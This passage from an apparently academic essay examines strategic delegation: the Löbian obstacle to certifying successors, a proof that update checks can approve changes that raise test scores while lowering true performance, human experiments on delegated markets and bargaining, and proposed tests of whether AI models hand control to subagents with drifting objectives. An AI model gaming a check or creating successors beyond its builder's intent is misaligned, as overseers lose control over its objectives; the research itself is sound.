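The Löbian obstacle limits which successors an agent can approve. It does not affect whether a handover would change the counterpart's behaviour, which is the source of the strategic gain. An agent that relied on proof might turn down a handover worth 2 because it could not certify the successor. Even if it could certify any successor it liked, it would gain nothing if the counterpart refused to adjust.

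The obstacle also affects some links more than others. A closed seller that must sell 6 units is easy to certify, because the first agent can inspect the order and see what the seller will do. A closed seller with a bonus of 3 is almost as easy, because its output follows from a short calculation. A faithful successor with many decisions ahead of it is harder to certify, because the first agent has to trust reasoning that has not happened yet. In a long chain with foresight, every link except the last depends on this kind of trust. A first agent that relied on proof would therefore have a reason to build the committed seller itself instead of leaving that to a later agent.

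Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests making trust easier by letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent doesn't have to endorse in advance every judgement the second might make. This would defeat the purpose of a strategic handover, because the first agent would keep the final decision and the counterpart would have no reason to believe the commitment.

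An agent can trust a successor's beliefs without sharing the successor's objective. The first agent and the successor with a bonus of 3 can agree on every fact about the market, including what the counterpart will do, and still want different sellers.

Checking each new successor before approving it may not protect the first agent either. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement to a program and reject everything else. Their proof uses an update that runs the check, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. A randomized check that may be wrong up to a third of the time fails as well. Limiting the length of the tests and the number of candidates makes a reliable check possible, but only for the score on those tests. Moser and colleagues also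 constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score.

The aggressive sellers can produce a similar decline even though each builder measures its successor perfectly. Each handover raises the builder's score, but the second and third lower the first agent's profit. In Moser and colleagues' chain, the same imperfect test approves every update, whereas in the sellers' chain the objective used to judge successors moves further from the first agent's with each new builder.

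## What experiments with people and AI systems show

The regress argument assumes that the first handover benefits whoever makes it. In the two-seller model, handing over raises a seller's profit because the counterpart cuts its sales when it faces a more aggressive successor. In economists' experiments, people playing the counterpart mostly refused to cut back as far as the theory predicts.

### Owners, managers and stubborn rivals

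Huck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with the same structure as the two-seller model, but five times as large. Each firm had one owner and one manager, played by students at Humboldt University in Berlin, 72 in all. At the start of each of 15 "years", both owners publicly chose their managers' contracts, and the managers then chose among four quantities. One contract rewarded profit alone. The other added a sales bonus worth 2.4 per unit on the two-seller model's scale, which is the equilibrium bonus when both sides delegate once. The bonus did not reduce the owner's profit, and theory predicts that every owner will choose it.

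The experiment had three versions with 24 students in each. The table converts the quantities to the two-seller model's scale. Its last row is a new calculation.

| | Theory | Same rival throughout, four output choices a year | New rival each year, four output choices | New rival each year, one output choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' choices of the bonus contract | all | 32 of 180 | 29 of 180 | 48 of 180 |
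| Output with the bonus, against a rival without it | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Output of that rival | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Rival's most profitable output | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Owners chose the bonus only about one time in five. In the version with a new rival each year and four output choices, nobody chose it in the last five years. Given how the managers behaved, the owners were right to avoid it. In the version with the same rival throughout, when only one owner chose the bonus, that owner earned 11.7 on average, compared with the 17.9 predicted by theory. Two firms without bonuses should earn 16 each.

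Experience can't be the whole explanation, since 28 of the 36 owners avoided the bonus in the first year. Huck and colleagues think people's usual tendency to cooperate may explain these early choices. In most experiments of this kind, cooperation then declines because people who don't cooperate earn more, but in this one they earned less.

Huck and colleagues describe the managers with a bonus as weaker than predicted and their rivals as tougher. Judging by the averages, the rivals were probably the main cause of the departure from the prediction. Given what their rivals sold, managers with the bonus would have earned the most by selling between 4.9 and 5.1 units, and they sold between 4.8 and 5.3. Managers without the bonus sold well above their most profitable output. In the version with fixed rivals, this lowered their firm's profit by about 1 and the other firm's by about 5, so it punished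 an aggressive rival at little loss to their own firm. Huck and colleagues attribute this behavior to a dislike of earning less than someone else. They suggest repeating the experiment with firms whose costs differ, where the predicted outcome might be less unequal.

A counterpart that barely cuts its output when a rival sells more would weaken the motive for every later handover as well as the first. In the version with one output choice a year, managers without a bonus sold 4.2 units against each other and 4.1 against a rival with a bonus, which sold about one unit more. They cut their output by about a tenth of a unit for each extra unit the rival sold, where theory predicts half. By a new calculation, an agent facing that response could raise its score by at most 0.3% by handing control on, whatever its bonus, compared with 12.5% in the two-seller model, so almost any cost of handing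 over would stop the chain before it started.

In the other two versions, managers without a bonus sold more against an aggressive rival than against an ordinary one. If counterparts respond like that, a builder may want a gentler successor, as price-setters do, but Huck and colleagues offered no contract that would make a manager gentler. The comparison is also imperfect because owners chose the contracts, so firms whose rivals had a bonus may have differed in other ways from firms whose rivals didn't.

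Other market experiments had mixed results. *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) reports that Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues (2016) found more support for the theory. Their owners did make managers more aggressive, by paying them less when competitors earned more. In *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, Du, Ye and Heywood (2013) studied a market where one owner wanted profit and the other wanted to maximise public welfare. When a robot played the manager, both owners put the predicted weight on sales. So people can apparently find the right contract when a machine carries it out.

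In *Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts*, by contrast, output did not vary with the type of contract or its terms. The paper suggests that the theory leaves out fairness. If a contract doesn't change what the successor does, a counterpart has no reason to react to it, so incentive delegation fails even against a counterpart that would otherwise have given way.

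### Bargaining through delegates

In the ultimatum game, a proposer and a responder divide a sum of money. The rules are the same as in Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game, where only the responder can gain from using a delegate.

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. Responders got a smaller share when their delegation was unobserved, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. In Koçkesen and Ok's model, the proposer would expect the delegate to be less willing to accept one.

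The proposers' gain did not come from commitment. Huck and colleagues mention that it may have come from the fact that a responder who refuses the offer also hurts the delegate. Sutan and Vranceanu, in *Lying about Delegation*, add that it may also have come from responders no longer being able to blame the proposer. They also point out that in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment the delegate's pay came on top of the money to be divided, so neither player had to give up any of it.

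Sutan and Vranceanu tested whether proposers would pretend to delegate. Their 255 participants in Dijon played a game over 200 units in which the responder was offered either 80 or 30. A proposer could let a delegate choose the offer, in which case the delegate earned 30 for the low offer and 20 for the high one. Alternatively, the proposer could make the low offer personally and pay the delegate 10 to take the blame. The responder saw only the offer and the claim about who had chosen it.

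If the responder accepted, a proposer who lied ended up with 160, and one who honestly made a high offer ended up with 120. If responders always accept the high offer, lying earns more on average only when they accept the low offer more than three quarters of the time. In a simpler game without delegates, responders accepted an offer of 30 only 54% of the time. Yet a substantial number of proposers lied, and on average they earned more than proposers did when lying was impossible. A fifth of the delegates refused to take part in the deception.

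Blame could also produce a regress. The delegate, too, gets nothing if the responder refuses, so a delegate who makes a low offer might also want a scapegoat. Delegates in Sutan and Vranceanu's experiment could not appoint one.

Delegating does not always help proposers. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) found that proposers who had to hire an agent from a competitive market made significantly higher offers than proposers who acted for themselves. They concluded that the result of delegating can depend on the agents' contracts and the responder's power to refuse.

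Delegation can also prevent a deal. *Bargaining through agents* (Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, 2000) compared people who bargained face to face with people who sent agents, and found that bargaining through agents was substantially less efficient. According to *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), talks in that experiment failed 6% of the time face to face and about 15% of the time when the person behind the agent had one chance to give instructions. If all deals are worth the same, that person's share has to rise by about a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%, to make up for the extra failures.

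The price limits that people set for their agents were the main cause of failure. Paying the agent a fixed fee rather than a commission made little difference, because people who paid a fixed fee set tighter limits to compensate. Schelling's house-buying company relies on the same kind of limit and could fail for the same reason.

A limit can also influence an agent when it allows the choice the agent would otherwise make. In the 2022 experiment, proposers gave an intermediary with no stake in the result a fixed offer, a suggestion, a maximum or a minimum. Intermediaries treated a maximum or minimum much like a suggestion of the same amount, unless it ruled out the offer they wanted to make. So an agent authorized to pay up to $16,000 may offer closer to $16,000 even when the seller would take less. Responders knew which kind of instruction the intermediary had but not the amount. The lowest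 offer they would accept was about the same for every kind, so a hidden limit gave the proposer no visible advantage.

### What a test of redelegation would need

In the experiment by Huck and colleagues, managers with the bonus contract met most of the conditions for the regress. Their objective differed from the owner's and they faced a rival who could react, but they could not appoint anyone else. The intermediaries in the 2022 experiment would be less useful for testing whether a delegate would delegate again, because people with no stake in the outcome have no strategic reason to delegate.

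An experimenter could extend the laboratory market by adding a stage where managers publicly choose contracts for deputies. The deputies would need a wider range of quantities, since the original four leave no room for a more aggressive seller. The experimenter would also have to assign the first bonus contracts, because owners rarely chose them. A second version could let owners choose contracts after learning that managers can appoint deputies. Comparing their choices with those of owners whose managers cannot appoint deputies would show whether expecting further delegation makes owners more reluctant to delegate.

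At the original payment rates, the gain from appointing a deputy would be large enough to notice if the theory were right. Suppose both managers have the bonus contract and only one can appoint a deputy. By a new calculation, that manager could earn about 7 German marks more by doing so over the 60 output choices in the longer versions, where participants earned 37.67 marks on average. But this assumes that the rival cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit it faces. If it cuts only a tenth of a unit, the extra pay falls to about 0.16 marks, and a manager's choice to keep control would reveal very little about the regress.

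A programmed rival that always makes its most profitable choice would avoid this problem. The experiment would then test whether a successor that would gain from redelegating notices the opportunity and takes it, whereas an experiment with human rivals tests whether redelegating benefits the successor in practice.

### Tests with AI systems

The language models that Oesterheld and colleagues tested on surrogate goals did not have to decide whether to appoint a successor, so the results provide little evidence about whether an AI system would start or continue a chain of handovers.

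The Center on Long-Term Risk plans tests that come closer. One would check whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering more robust alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. Another would give a model a high-stakes decision and the time and tools to investigate, then check whether it looks for relevant information before committing. The Center intends to begin with conversations, move on to negotiations in which models delegate to subagents, and later use more elaborate settings such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy.

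These are plans, and the Center's agenda gives only an informal impression of how models perform. The Center has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, though they help with some conceptual tasks. It thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how well findings from today's models will apply to later ones. It also worries that discouraging hasty commitments could delay useful ones, including those that make conflict less destructive.

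A model that endorses irreversible commitments too readily would be dangerous in the contest where both sides can demand 60%. But it would not necessarily create a long chain of successors, because it might choose a closed subagent.

An experimenter could test for redelegation by making a model an open subagent, giving it a different objective from its builder's, and letting it create another subagent where the counterpart can see. A separate test would make a model the builder and check whether it expects its subagent to delegate again or looks only one step ahead, as many contestants on *The Price Is Right* do.

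The experimenter would also have to check that the model had adopted the objective in its prompt. The students in Berlin who were paid more when their own firm made more profit still gave up some of that pay, apparently because they minded falling behind. A model might likewise be told that each sale earns a bonus of 3 on top of the market price and still pursue ordinary profit. If it then kept control, the experimenter could not tell whether it had foreseen the rest of the chain or had ignored the bonus. The experimenter could check by first asking the model to choose a quantity against a counterpart that sells 3 units. It should sell 6 units if it has adopted the bonus and 4.5 if it pursues only ordinary profit.
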